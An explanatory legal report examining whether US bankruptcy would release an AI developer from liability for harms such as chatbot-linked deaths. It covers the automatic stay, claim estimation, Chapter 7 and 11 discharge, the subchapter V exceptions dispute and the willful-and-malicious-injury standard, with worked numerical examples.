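# Whether bankruptcy would free an AI developer from liability for harm

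## How a bankruptcy deals with claims for harm

Bankruptcy is a federal court process for people and companies that cannot pay what they owe. A court supervises the debtor's property, and the people with a right to payment share it in an order that Congress has largely fixed. Congress enacted the rules in 1978 as the Bankruptcy Code, which U.S. Courts' *Process*, the judiciary's guide, describes as the uniform federal law for all bankruptcy cases. Many debtors receive a discharge, a court-backed release from personal liability for their earlier debts. Some kinds of debt, including debts for fraud, survive as exceptions to discharge.

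How these rules would treat an AI developer (a company that builds an AI system and releases it or runs it for others) has only recently become a practical question. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Plaintiffs have also sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that some misuse of advanced models could do so much harm that full compensation would make even the richest developers insolvent. If a court has found a developer liable, or would, what happens to that liability when the developer cannot pay?

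### What filing does

A case normally starts when the debtor files a petition. Companies mostly choose between two chapters of the Code. According to the U.S. Courts, they file under Chapter 7 to liquidate or Chapter 11 to reorganize.

In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over the company's assets, turns them into cash and pays creditors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands. It involves no repayment plan, and companies use it to liquidate and close, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Montana's *Chapter 7*. Engineer.ai Corp., the parent of the app-building company Builder.ai, entered Chapter 7 in Delaware in June 2025. The law firm guide Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* calls this the first prominent AI insolvency of the current cycle, though the case centered on allegations of fraud and inflated AI capabilities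 and settled little about how courts will treat AI assets.

In Chapter 11, the existing management usually stays in charge. The company becomes a "debtor in possession", with most of a trustee's powers and duties, and it normally proposes a plan that sets what each class of creditors receives. The court's approval of the plan is called confirmation. The company may still be trading when the case ends, or it may sell its business during the case and divide the proceeds among its creditors.

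Under either chapter, filing the petition immediately triggers the automatic stay (U.S. Code, *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 362*). Nobody may then begin or continue a lawsuit against the debtor over something that happened before the filing, enforce an earlier judgment, or otherwise try to collect an earlier debt. A family in the third week of a wrongful-death trial against a developer would have to stop, and a plaintiff who had already won could not seize the company's bank account. In Chapter 11, the halt to lawsuits lasts until the court grants or denies a discharge, or closes or dismisses the case, whichever comes first. In a company's Chapter 7 case, it lasts until the court closes or dismisses the case.

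Prosecutors can continue a criminal case despite the automatic stay. Government agencies can also keep enforcing their police and regulatory powers, but they cannot collect a money judgment. So a state attorney general could still ask a court to order a dangerous model off the market, but would have to wait with other creditors to collect any fine. Law360's *Understanding The Automatic Stay In Bankruptcy* (2014) lists the debtor's corporate affiliates, officers and codefendants among those the stay does not automatically protect.

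The stay helps the developer, but it also protects injured people from each other. Outside bankruptcy, the first plaintiff to win and collect can keep the money, so if the company can't pay everyone, people with slower lawyers or later injuries may get nothing. In bankruptcy, claimants instead share a pool of assets called the estate.

### What counts as a claim

To share in the pool, a person needs a claim, which the U.S. Code's *§ 101. Definitions* defines very broadly. Under § 101(5), a claim is a right to payment, whether or not a court has entered judgment on it. The right can be unliquidated (nobody knows the amount), contingent (it depends on an event that may not happen), unmatured (not yet due) or disputed (the debtor denies owing anything). A right to a court order, such as an order to perform a contract, also counts if the breach it would remedy gives rise to a right to payment.

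Parents who blame a chatbot for their child's death and have sued its developer have a claim when the developer files for bankruptcy, even if trial is two years away. The claim counts although it is disputed and unliquidated, meaning that its amount has not been determined. A business also has a claim if the developer's AI agent has broken into its systems, even if the business has not yet hired a lawyer. It is harder to determine whether injuries that have not yet happened count as claims.

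Section 101(12) then defines a debt as "liability on a claim", so the parents' claim against the developer is also the developer's debt to them. A discharge releases debts, so the broader the meaning of "claim", the more liability a discharge can release.

Congress deliberately made the definition of a claim broad. Under the law before 1978, contingent and unmatured claims were generally not "provable", so their holders could not take part in the case. Bloomberg Law's *The Toolbox* explains the new definition as a way to secure both a broad discharge and broad participation in the estate. An injured person with an unproven case against a developer can therefore seek a share of the estate, but the bankruptcy may also free the developer from the debt.

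### Putting a number on a disputed injury

A creditor makes a claim by filing a short form called a proof of claim. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 502. Allowance of claims or interests*, the claim is allowed unless someone with a stake in the case objects. A developer facing a large injury claim would very likely object, and so might suppliers it owes money, since paying one creditor leaves less for the others. For most claims, the bankruptcy judge then decides the dollar amount as of the date the bankruptcy petition was filed.

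Some claims would take years to resolve, so section 502(c) requires the court to estimate any contingent or unliquidated claim if resolving it fully would "unduly delay" the case. According to the Senate report on the 1978 law, this is because all claims against the debtor must be converted into dollar amounts. Otherwise, nobody can calculate each creditor's share. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has treated estimation as a matter for the bankruptcy court's discretion.

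Bankruptcy treats injury and death claims differently from other claims because Congress limited what bankruptcy judges may decide about them. Under § 157 in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 6—Bankruptcy Judges* (2022), a bankruptcy judge may estimate personal injury and wrongful death claims to confirm a plan, but may not fix or estimate them to determine payouts. Section 157(b)(5) sends the trial to a federal district court, either where the bankruptcy is pending or where the claim arose, and the district court handling the bankruptcy chooses which. The U.S. Code's *§ 1411. Jury trials* preserves any right to a jury that the claimant already had.

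Injury claims can therefore be valued twice in a Chapter 11 case, once as a group and once individually. The bankruptcy judge may estimate the total value of all pending injury claims at, say, $1 billion, to weigh the victims' votes on the plan and judge whether the plan can work. That estimate does not entitle any family to a particular sum. A verdict or, more often, a settlement determines the value of each family's claim.

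The right to a trial is hard to manage when there are many claimants. *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, from the bankruptcy of the asbestos company UNR, concerns the creditors' committee's request that Judge Hart let some 17,000 asbestos claims go to trial. A widely used chatbot could plausibly produce that many claims, and a right to a jury would then probably matter most as leverage in negotiations.

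It is also unclear how many AI harms the special rule covers. It plainly covers death, but it may not cover mental distress, which features in the ChatGPT suits. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Defamation and IIED Claims Are Not ‘Personal Injury Torts’* reports that David Thuma, a bankruptcy judge in New Mexico, read "personal injury tort" narrowly and ruled that a bankruptcy court could try claims for defamation and intentional infliction of emotional distress. On that reading, a bankruptcy judge might decide the case of a user whom a chatbot drove into a breakdown, while the district court would hear the case of a family whose relative died. A company that lost money when an AI agent broke into its network would have no personal injury, so its claim would follow the ordinary procedure.

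### The order of payment

Secured creditors, usually lenders with a right to particular property, are paid first from the value of that property. If it is worth less than the loan, the lender has an ordinary unsecured claim for the rest.

The claims in the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 507*, a list of ten priorities, come next. For a company, the priorities that usually matter are the costs of the bankruptcy case (including lawyers' fees), recent wages up to a cap, and certain taxes. Only the tenth priority is for injury claims, and it covers death or injury that a debtor caused by operating a vehicle or vessel while intoxicated. People hurt by a defective product, AI or otherwise, have no comparable priority.

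People with claims for harm are general unsecured creditors, alongside the cloud provider and the landlord. The U.S. Code's *§ 726. Distribution of property of the estate*, which governs Chapter 7, requires that this group be paid pro rata, so each creditor gets the same percentage of its claim. Creditors who filed late without a good excuse are paid next, followed by fines, penalties and punitive damages, to the extent that they do not compensate for actual financial loss. Interest is paid after that, and anything left goes back to the debtor.

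### An invented developer

A hypothetical developer's assets sell for $300 million. It owes $100 million to secured lenders, whose collateral covers the loan, and $180 million to suppliers. The bankruptcy case costs $20 million. Courts have awarded $1,000 million in compensatory damages to people its systems harmed, and another $600 million in punitive damages and penalties. To keep the sums simple, the developer has no unpaid wages or taxes, and all its creditors filed their claims on time.

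In Chapter 7, $120 million goes to the lenders and the costs of the case. That leaves $180 million to cover $1,180 million in supplier claims and compensatory damages, so each of these creditors gets about 15.3 cents on the dollar.

| Creditor | Owed | Receives |
|---|---|---|
| Secured lenders | $100m | $100m |
| Costs of the case | $20m | $20m |
| Suppliers | $180m | $27.5m |
| Victims, compensatory damages | $1,000m | $152.5m |
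| Punitive damages and penalties | $600m | $0 |

The victims receive $847.5 million less than they are owed in compensatory damages. The assets would have to sell for more than $1.3 billion before any money went to punitive damages and penalties.

How much the victims recover depends heavily on the sale price, because the lenders and the lawyers take their $120 million first. If the same assets sold for half as much, $150 million, only $30 million would be left, and the victims would get $25.4 million, a sixth of what they would get at the full price. AI companies seem especially exposed to the risk of a low sale price. Their main assets are often model weights (the numbers that encode a trained model), datasets and licenses, and Baker Donelson warns that a model's value may collapse if key engineers leave, if privacy rules block the transfer of the training data, or if a license for the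 underlying model ends on sale.

The victims' recovery also depends on how much collateral the lenders hold. Suppose the assets again sell for $300 million, but the lenders' collateral accounts for only $60 million of that. The other $40 million of the loan becomes an unsecured claim, every unsecured creditor gets about 18 cents on the dollar, and the victims' total rises to roughly $180 million. Loan terms that a developer agreed to long before it harmed anyone can therefore reduce what its victims receive by tens of millions of dollars.

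Chapter 11 could produce different figures, since a working business may be worth more than its parts and creditors can agree to other terms. But a creditor who rejects a Chapter 11 plan must still get at least the Chapter 7 figure, which is what a liquidation would have paid.

### The argument to test

The argument that bankruptcy would free an AI developer from liability for harm rests on five premises, and it fails at least in part if any of them is false. That table alone therefore doesn't show that bankruptcy has freed the developer from liability.

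1. The harm is a claim. For injuries that happened before the filing this is plainly true, however strongly the developer disputes them.
2. The developer gets a discharge. That depends on which chapter it files under and on whether it stays in business.
3. No exception to discharge applies. A debt that falls within an exception survives, and the creditor can go on trying to collect it.
4. The discharge, and not a lack of money, is what leaves victims unpaid. The invented developer had $300 million of assets and $1.6 billion of damages and penalties to pay, so it would have fallen short even if bankruptcy law did not exist.
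5. Nobody else has to pay. Founders, a parent company, an insurer or the buyer of the business might each owe the victims something in their own right.

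## Which companies are released from their debts

Bankruptcy frees an AI developer from liability only if the developer receives a discharge, and many failed companies never do. Under section 524 of the Bankruptcy Code, a discharge bars creditors from suing or taking other steps to collect a debt "as a personal liability of the debtor". Whether a company receives a discharge depends mostly on whether it is still in business at the end of the case. A company can liquidate in Chapter 7, or it can close or reorganize through a Chapter 11 plan. A small enough company can also use subchapter V, a faster form of Chapter 11.

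### Liquidation in Chapter 7

Under section 727(a) of title 11 of the U.S. Code, the court must grant a Chapter 7 debtor a discharge unless one of twelve conditions applies. The first is that "the debtor is not an individual". An individual here means a human being, so no corporation, partnership or limited liability company can receive a Chapter 7 discharge, even if its managers behaved honestly.

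Most of the other conditions concern misconduct, such as hiding assets, destroying records or lying to the court, and make no difference when the debtor is a company. In *Swearingen v. Templar Companies LLC* (2021), a plaintiff asked the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio to deny a limited liability company a discharge under the rule against moving or hiding property to cheat creditors. The court wrote that proving every allegation would be "of no avail", since the company would not get a discharge anyway.

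Before 1978, companies could receive a discharge after liquidation, and Bloomberg Law notes that from October 1973 they did not have to apply for one. The Senate report on the 1978 law says such discharges were rare in practice and that the law ended them to avoid "trafficking in corporate shells". A shell is a company that still exists on paper but has no business. If liquidation wiped out its debts, someone could buy the shell for its name or tax losses and start again.

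Builder.ai's parent, Engineer.ai Corp., is a corporation, so its Chapter 7 case cannot end in a discharge. Suppose a customer proves that the company lied about its software, the court puts the customer's loss at $1 million, and the trustee pays 5 cents on the dollar. The company still owes $950,000, and after the case closes no discharge stops the customer from suing for it. But a lawsuit would waste money, because the trustee's job is to sell everything of value, which leaves the company with no product, staff or income.

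The exceptions to discharge make no difference in a case like this, because a debt for fraud and an unpaid electricity bill both survive, and neither creditor can collect anything more. After Chapter 7, the hypothetical developer with $300 million of assets would still owe its victims $847.5 million in compensatory damages but would have nothing left to pay them with. The surviving debt would matter only if the company later came into money or somebody tried to revive it.

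### Closing through a Chapter 11 plan

A company can also close through Chapter 11, where its own managers usually run the sale instead of a trustee, but it does not receive a discharge by doing so. Under § 1141(d)(3) of the U.S. Code (*Effect of confirmation*), confirming a plan does not discharge the debtor if three conditions are met: the plan liquidates all or substantially all of the property, the debtor does not engage in business afterwards, and the debtor would have been denied a discharge in Chapter 7. Every company meets the last condition because only individuals can receive a discharge in Chapter 7.

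Section 1141(d)(3) denies a discharge only if all three conditions hold, so a company that stays in business can still get one after selling most of what it owns. For example, a developer might sell its chatbot, its models and its computing contracts but keep a consulting team of twelve people. If the team counts as a business, § 1141(d)(3) does not apply, and confirmation releases the company from its old debts. The provision sets no minimum size for the continuing business, though a court might well refuse to count a token operation. People with large injury claims against a developer therefore have reason to check what business it keeps, since the developer has an incentive to keep one running to get the discharge.

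### Staying in business through a Chapter 11 plan

A developer that reorganizes and stays in business gets the broadest release. Under § 1141(d)(1), confirmation of the plan discharges the company from any debt that arose before the confirmation date, unless the plan or the court's order provides otherwise. This applies whether or not the creditor filed a claim, the court allowed it, or the creditor voted for the plan. The discharge takes effect on the day the court confirms the plan, and from then on the company owes its old creditors only what the plan promises them. An individual in Chapter 11 normally has to finish the payments under the plan before getting a discharge.

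Suppose the invented developer's business is worth $400 million as a going concern but only $300 million in a Chapter 7 liquidation. If the business keeps operating, $280 million remains after $120 million goes to the lenders and the costs of the case. That covers about 23.7 cents on the dollar of the $1,180 million in supplier claims and compensatory damages. The victims get $237 million of their $1 billion in compensatory damages, which is $85 million more than they would get in Chapter 7. Confirmation of the reorganization plan then releases the company from the other $763 million and, with narrow exceptions, from $600 million of punitive damages and penalties.

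So the victims do better in the case that ends with a discharge than in the one that doesn't. But if one of the company's models succeeds and the company is worth $3 billion five years later, people whose damages went mostly unpaid cannot come back for the rest. They gain from the recovery only if the plan paid them partly in shares. This matters more for an AI developer than for a chain of car washes because the plan fixes everyone's payment at one moment, and an AI company's value can change so much in a few years.

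Without the discharge, however, there might be no recovery to share, because few lenders would finance a company that still owed $763 million in old damages. If the business closed for lack of funds, the victims would receive only the Chapter 7 amount.

A discharge does not automatically benefit the company's old owners. Creditors vote on a plan in classes, and the court can impose the plan on a class that votes no only under certain conditions, which Judge Lagoa (2025) sets out for the Eleventh Circuit in *In re 2 Monkey Trading, LLC*. The main condition is the absolute priority rule, which requires that either the plan pays the objecting class in full or nobody ranking below that class keeps anything on account of their lower-ranking claims or shares. The rule guards against a plan that is, in the Supreme Court's words, "too good a deal for the debtor's owners". Shareholders rank last,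 so if the victims form a class and vote no, the founders and investors lose their shares unless the victims are paid in full.

### Why the list of exceptions leaves companies out

Section 523(a) of the U.S. Code lists the debts that survive a discharge. Lagoa counts twenty-one kinds, including debts for fraud, willful and malicious injury, and government fines. But the list's opening words limit it to individuals: a discharge "does not discharge an individual debtor" from these debts. Section 1141(d)(2) repeats the limit for Chapter 11, applying the list to "a debtor who is an individual".

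Many of the debts on the list would make no sense for a company, such as child support, debts to a former spouse, student loans, a prisoner's court fees, and damages for drunk driving. Others could apply to a company, so the list's contents do not explain why Congress left companies out.

A statement that accompanied the 1978 law gives a better reason. It says that a reorganizing company must be able to show its creditors "a fixed list of liabilities" so that they and others can make intelligent decisions. If claims for deliberate injury could survive the plan, someone thinking of investing $50 million in a reorganized developer might have to wait years to learn whether it owed nothing or $500 million. The Senate report adds, in discussing tax debts from a company's earlier fraud, that creditors who take over a company should not bear the burden of acts that were not their fault.

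That second argument has some force for AI harms. Suppose a developer owes damages to 1,000 people it harmed through carelessness and 50 it harmed on purpose, and the plan gives all of them shares in the reorganized company. If the debts to the 50 survived, the company would pay them out of profits that would otherwise belong to all 1,050. An exception to discharge therefore works a little like higher priority in repayment, partly at the other victims' expense. The argument is weaker when the old owners keep their shares, because they also gain from the release.

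An ordinary Chapter 11 reorganization releases a company even from debts for deliberate harm, which is hard to defend to the people it hurt. Suppose an engineer and a startup together send an AI agent to destroy a rival's data, and a court orders both to pay $50 million. The engineer would still owe the debt after filing for bankruptcy, because it is for willful and malicious injury, but the startup would be released from it once the court confirmed its Chapter 11 plan. In *Spring Valley Farms* (1989), the Eleventh Circuit said that section 523, which preserves such debts against individuals, "is not applicable" to corporate debtors in Chapter 11. Congress has since added one exception, section 1141(d)(6), which preserves certain fraud and tax debts against corporations, mostly for the government's benefit.

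### Small companies and the 2019 law

Congress created subchapter V in 2019 for businesses that could not afford an ordinary Chapter 11 case, and it took effect in February 2020. *Subchapter V Bankruptcy Just Got Supersized*, by the lawyer Lance Martin (2026), lists the features that matter most to creditors. Only the debtor may propose a plan, and it must file one within 90 days. Unless the court orders otherwise, there is no creditors' committee, so injured people have no shared lawyers paid from the company's assets. A trustee joins every case to help the sides agree, but the managers normally keep running the company.

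The largest change is that the owners can keep the company without paying the victims in full, even if every creditor votes no, because the absolute priority rule does not apply. In exchange, section 1191 of the U.S. Code requires the plan to commit the company's projected disposable income to creditors for at least three years, or up to five if the court so orders, or to distribute property worth as much. Disposable income is what is left after the spending needed to continue, preserve or operate the business. A young AI company that spends all its revenue on computing power may not have any. Victims who reject the plan would then be guaranteed only what they would receive in a Chapter 7 liquidation.

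If every voting class accepts the plan, the company gets the ordinary Chapter 11 discharge at confirmation. If a class rejects the plan and the court imposes it anyway, section 1192 delays the discharge until the company completes the three to five years of payments, and excludes any debt "of the kind specified in section 523(a)". Courts disagree about whether that phrase brings in all of section 523(a), including its limit to individuals, or only its list of debts.

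### The dispute over section 1192

*2 Monkey Trading* began as a dispute over drinking glasses that look as if a bullet has struck the side. BenShot, a family business, makes them in the United States. Two companies, 2 Monkey Trading and Lucky Shot USA, imported similar glasses from China and advertised them as American-made. BenShot sued, and a jury in Wisconsin found for it on every claim and awarded punitive damages. The jury also found that the importers had acted maliciously or in intentional disregard of BenShot's rights.

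The importers soon filed under subchapter V. BenShot argued that the award was a debt for willful and malicious injury and would therefore survive the bankruptcy. A Florida bankruptcy court dismissed the argument because the importers were companies. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit reversed that ruling by two votes to one.

Lagoa's opinion starts with section 1192, which grants a discharge to "the debtor", a term that covers both people and companies in the Code. The section excludes debts of the kind listed in section 523(a), and the definition of debt is the same whoever owes it. On this reading, section 1192 refers to the list so that Congress did not have to repeat it. The words "individual debtor" at the top of the list would mean that people cannot discharge these debts, without settling whether companies can.

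The importers replied that the opening words of section 523(a) are part of what it specifies. Their best evidence was that when Congress created subchapter V in 2019, it added section 1192 to the discharges named in those opening words. Section 523(a) now provides that a discharge under section 1192 does not free "an individual debtor" from the listed debts. If section 1192 already made those debts survive for every debtor, this addition had no effect. The Ninth Circuit's Bankruptcy Appellate Panel, a group of bankruptcy judges who hear appeals from other bankruptcy judges, accepted this argument in *Off-Spec Solutions* (2023).

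Lagoa answered that the opening words were full of such repetition before 2019. For instance, they also name section 727, which gives a discharge only to individuals. The federal government, which supported BenShot, described the edit as one of about thirty housekeeping changes, and the court doubted that Congress would exempt every company that way. But making companies remain liable for twenty-one kinds of debt, most of which they could previously discharge in Chapter 11, was also a large change to make through a cross-reference.

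BenShot's strongest point comes from § 1141, which § 523(a) also lists in its opening words. If "individual debtor" limited every discharge listed there, it would cancel § 1141(d)(6), which applies to corporations. The panel in *Off-Spec* drew the opposite conclusion from § 1141(d)(6), reasoning that Congress writes "corporation" when it wants a corporation to remain liable for a debt listed in § 523(a), and that it did not do so in § 1192. Lagoa called the question "a close call" but also held that the text was unambiguous, which is awkward.

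The Fourth Circuit in *Cleary Packaging* (2022) and the Fifth Circuit in *GFS Industries* (2024) had already ruled for creditors. Both also relied on the law's purpose. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that they saw the law as a compromise in which Congress dropped the absolute priority rule for small companies and in return made some of their debts survive. That would explain why the exceptions depend on the vote. If the owners of a small company keep it over their creditors' objections, the company still owes its debts for fraud and deliberate injury.

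The exceptions no longer apply if the creditors agree to the plan. A Georgia bankruptcy court ruled this way in February 2025 in *Halo Human Resources v. American Dental*, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025). Each class of creditors decides by a qualified majority, so a family that votes no can lose its exception if enough other members of its class vote yes.

The Supreme Court does not appear to have taken up the question. Wright (2026), in *No More Monkeying Around*, calls it a circuit split, but all three federal appeals courts that have ruled agree, and the main authority on the other side is a panel of bankruptcy judges. Most bankruptcy courts had sided with the companies, as Judge Luck noted in his *2 Monkey Trading* dissent, but some have adopted the appeals courts' view since the first of those rulings. Even within the Ninth Circuit, Bankruptcy Judge Hercher reached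 the same result as the Fourth and Fifth Circuits, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Nondischargeability Is a ‘Thing’ for Corporate Subchapter V Debtors, Judge Thorne Says*.

None of the three appeals courts covers California or Delaware. A San Francisco startup incorporated in Delaware can usually file in either state, and in California its lawyers would cite *Off-Spec*. Even where the exceptions apply, a debt for fraud or for willful and malicious injury survives only if the creditor asks the bankruptcy court to rule that it does, under § 523(c)(1). A startup that was merely careless is released from the debt on either reading, because carelessness is not one of the exceptions.

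### How a startup with huge claims can qualify

Congress has just raised Subchapter V's debt ceiling. For cases filed on or after November 10, 2026, it is $7.5 million, up from $3,424,000, and it will rise with inflation every three years. The committee text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7730* (Cline, 2026), counts only "noncontingent liquidated" debts toward the ceiling. An undecided injury claim has no fixed amount, so it does not count, and a company facing dozens of wrongful-death suits may still be eligible. Martin notes that a company can qualify with potential obligations far above $7.5 million.

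Suppose a startup owes $3 million to a cloud provider, $2 million to an unsecured lender and $1.5 million to its founders. Forty families have also sued it for $10 million each, and no case has reached a verdict. The company may owe $406.5 million in total, but only $5 million counts toward the ceiling, which excludes the families' undecided claims and loans from insiders such as the founders.

The families still hold claims, however, so the discharge can release $400 million of liability that does not count toward the ceiling. If the startup commits $5 million of income over five years and the families prove their full losses, they share about $4.9 million, a little over 1 cent on the dollar. The founders can keep the company under that plan. In the Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits, families who rejected the plan as a class and proved willful and malicious injury could keep collecting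 the rest.

The count covers the company's debts when the case begins. If one jury had awarded $10 million the week before the filing, the countable debts would have been $15 million and the startup would not have qualified. A startup in this position therefore has a strong reason to file before the first verdict.

The largest developers cannot use this route. Cline's text excludes companies that file public reports under the securities laws, and those companies' affiliates. It also excludes groups of affiliated debtors whose countable debts total more than $7.5 million. A startup in which a listed technology company holds a large voting stake might be excluded as an affiliate. Creditors can also challenge a company's eligibility.

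| Route | Does the company get a discharge? | Do the § 523(a) exceptions apply to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 7 | No | No need: every unpaid debt survives |
| Chapter 11 plan that liquidates and closes the company | No | No need: every unpaid debt survives |
| Chapter 11 plan that keeps the company in business | Yes, at confirmation | No, apart from the debts in § 1141(d)(6) |
| Subchapter V, every voting class accepts | Yes, at confirmation | No, apart from the debts in § 1141(d)(6) |
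| Subchapter V, court imposes the plan | Yes, after three to five years of payments | Yes in the Fourth, Fifth and Eleventh Circuits; no under *Off-Spec*; unsettled elsewhere |

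## Willful and malicious injury applied to AI harms

Some debts can survive a bankruptcy discharge, and the exception for willful and malicious injury is the closest to what many plaintiffs accuse AI developers of. The exception applies to founders and other people who file for bankruptcy themselves. In three federal circuits, it also applies to a small company if a court imposes the company's subchapter V plan on unwilling creditors. Whether the exception covers a debt depends mostly on what the debtor wanted or knew when it acted.

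### The words of the exception

The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to discharge* lets a debt survive bankruptcy if it is "for willful and malicious injury by the debtor to another entity", or to that entity's property. An entity can be a person, a company or a government, so both a bereaved family and a business that lost its database to an AI agent could invoke the exception.

Courts disagree about whether the injury must come from a tort, a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. *The Supreme Court and the Discharge of Debts in Consumer Bankruptcy Cases* (Norberg, 2025) cites the Ninth Circuit for the view that it must. The Fifth Circuit has accepted that a breach of contract can be enough if the debtor meant to cause the injury or it was substantially certain to follow. If a developer deliberately trained a model on a hospital's confidential records, and the hospital could prove only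 a breach of contract, the hospital's claim might survive the developer's bankruptcy in Texas but not in California.

The word "malicious" adds less to the legal test than it seems to. *Debtor Malice* (2018), a law review article, describes malice as one way bankruptcy law separates debts that society will forgive from those it won't. In the Ninth Circuit, an injury is malicious if it comes from a wrongful act, done intentionally, that necessarily causes injury and has no just cause or excuse. A developer that shuts down a dangerous companion chatbot, knowing that one dependent user will suffer badly, has an excuse. The Fifth Circuit treats "willful and malicious" as a single concept with a single test, a view repeated in *Gene Koury Auto v. Westmoreland*.

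The creditor has to prove its case, but only on the balance of probabilities. It must also file a complaint in the bankruptcy court, normally within 60 days of the first date set for the meeting of creditors. A creditor that misses the deadline usually can't use the exception, even if the injury was deliberate.

### *Kawaauhau v. Geiger*

The Supreme Court settled the meaning of "willful" in a medical case, *Kawaauhau v. Geiger*. In 1983 Margaret Kawaauhau went to Dr. Paul Geiger with an injured foot, and he hospitalized her because of the risk of infection. According to Justice Ginsburg (1998), he gave her oral penicillin although he knew that intravenous penicillin would work better. He testified that he thought she wanted to keep the cost down. While he was away, the doctors covering for him decided to transfer her to an infectious disease specialist. When Geiger returned, he canceled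 the transfer and stopped all her antibiotics, believing that the infection had subsided. Her condition worsened within days, and she lost her right leg below the knee.

A jury awarded Kawaauhau and her husband about $355,000. Geiger, who had no malpractice insurance, moved to Missouri and filed for bankruptcy after the couple began taking part of his wages there. The bankruptcy judge thought his treatment fell so far below the proper standard that it counted as willful and malicious. The full Eighth Circuit disagreed. Judge Arnold (1997) limited the exception to "what the law has for generations called an intentional tort", and the Supreme Court unanimously affirmed.

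Ginsburg's main argument was that "willful" describes the injury, so the debtor must have intended the injury and not just the act that led to it. A driver who turns left without checking for oncoming traffic intends to turn, but not to crash. On the couple's reading, the exception could cover every such accident, and knowing breaches of contract as well. It would also make other exceptions pointless. Congress had separately preserved debts for injuries caused by drunk driving and for "malicious or reckless" failures to keep certain commitments to bank regulators, which would hardly have been necessary if all deliberate acts that end in harm were already covered.

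*Geiger* narrowed the law considerably. Rountree, in *The willful and malicious injury exception to discharge in bankruptcy*, traces the older approach to *Tinker v. Colwell* (1904), which let courts infer malice from any intentional act that necessarily caused injury. Courts had used that standard for most of a century. The Fifth Circuit had defined "willful and malicious" as "without just cause or excuse", but Judge Politz (1998) acknowledged in *Caton v. Trudeau* that *Geiger* had displaced that definition.

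Bankruptcy can therefore discharge debts for both negligence (failing to take reasonable care) and recklessness (knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk). If plaintiffs win AI lawsuits, most of the judgments are likely to be for one of these. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, which leaves plaintiffs to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. A startup that uses a cheap safety filter although it knows a better one exists is in much the same position as Geiger when he prescribed oral penicillin.

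The couple also argued that malpractice debts should survive bankruptcy as a matter of policy, at least when the doctor was reckless or uninsured. Ginsburg replied that Congress could make that choice but had not.

### What counts as substantially certain

Tort law can treat an injury as intentional even if the person who caused it didn't want it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the common law, gives the example of a man who throws a bomb into an office to kill one person, knowing that a second person is also there. He doesn't want to hurt the second person, but the law treats that injury as intentional too because he knows the bomb is substantially certain to cause it.

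Bankruptcy courts have mostly applied this idea to § 523(a)(6), but they disagree about whether the certainty has to exist in the debtor's mind. The leading case for the objective view is the Fifth Circuit's *Miller v. J.D. Abrams* (1998), a trade secrets dispute between an employer and a former employee. Under *Miller*, an injury is willful if there was either "an objective substantial certainty of harm" or a subjective motive to cause harm. Under the first test, a debtor who sincerely expected no harm can still have caused a willful injury.

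The Ninth Circuit looks at what the debtor believed. In *Petralia v. Jercich* (2001), an employer who could afford to pay an employee's commissions chose to spend the money on his own investments, including a horse ranch. Under the resulting test, as stated in a California bankruptcy decision reproduced by the legal research site Alexi, the debtor must have had a motive to injure or have believed that injury was substantially certain. Jercich wanted the money rather than to hurt anyone, but he knew that an unpaid employee would be worse off, which met the test. A year later, in *Carrillo v. Su*, the same court refused to apply an objective test to a van driver who had run a red light and injured a pedestrian. It reasoned that an objective test would come too close to making debts for recklessness survive bankruptcy.

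The Ninth Circuit has the stronger argument. Ginsburg described an unintended injury as one "neither desired nor in fact anticipated by the debtor", and the words "in fact" point to what the debtor actually expected. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because *Su* also allows a judge to infer from the circumstances what a debtor must have known. A founder who says he never imagined that deleting a hospital's drug records would hurt a patient is unlikely to succeed with that defense in either circuit.

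The difference matters most for debtors who are sincere but badly wrong, and they may be especially common among AI startups. A founder might truly believe that a last-minute patch has fixed a fault in a drug-dosing tool, when any competent engineer would have known it could not work. The debt to an injured patient might then survive bankruptcy in Houston but not in San Francisco. *Off-Spec* exempts small companies from the exceptions to discharge, which gives a developer that can choose where to file a second reason to prefer California.

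### Alex Jones and the wording of a verdict

Most creditors who invoke the exception have already won in another court, and that court's decision can determine the bankruptcy ruling. The largest recent example is the case of Alex Jones, the broadcaster who told his audience that the Sandy Hook school massacre was a hoax. Families of the murdered children sued him in Connecticut and Texas for defamation and intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

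Jones lost before either jury considered damages. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas recounts in its *Memorandum Decision on Connecticut Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment Against Jones* (2023) that the Connecticut court entered a default judgment against him after he repeatedly disobeyed orders to hand over evidence. His company filed under subchapter V in July 2022, while the damages were still undecided, but Judge Christopher Lopez let the lawsuits continue. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the Connecticut award was about $1.4 billion and the Texas judgment about $50 million. Jones filed for bankruptcy himself in December 2022.

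In October 2023 Lopez ruled, without a trial, that more than $1.1 billion of this debt would survive, as Insurance Journal's *Alex Jones Must Pay $1.1 Billion of Sandy Hook Damages Despite Bankruptcy* (2023) reported. Above the Law, a legal news site, gives the breakdown for Connecticut:

| Part of the Connecticut award | Amount | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $965m | Survives |
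| Punitive damages under the state's unfair trade practices law | $150m | Survives |
| Attorneys' fees, awarded as common-law punitive damages | $323m | Undecided without a trial |

Lopez relied on collateral estoppel, the rule that a party cannot reargue an issue that another court has already decided. The rule applies only if the first court decided the same issue, so he studied the jury instructions. He concluded, in a passage that Good Morning America quotes, that the compensatory damages "flow from the allegation of intent to harm the Plaintiffs" and not from allegations of recklessness. But the jury could have awarded the attorneys' fees for recklessness alone, and *Geiger* puts reckless injury outside the exception, so Lopez denied the families an immediate ruling on $323 million. The Texas families also won only part of what they asked for without a trial.

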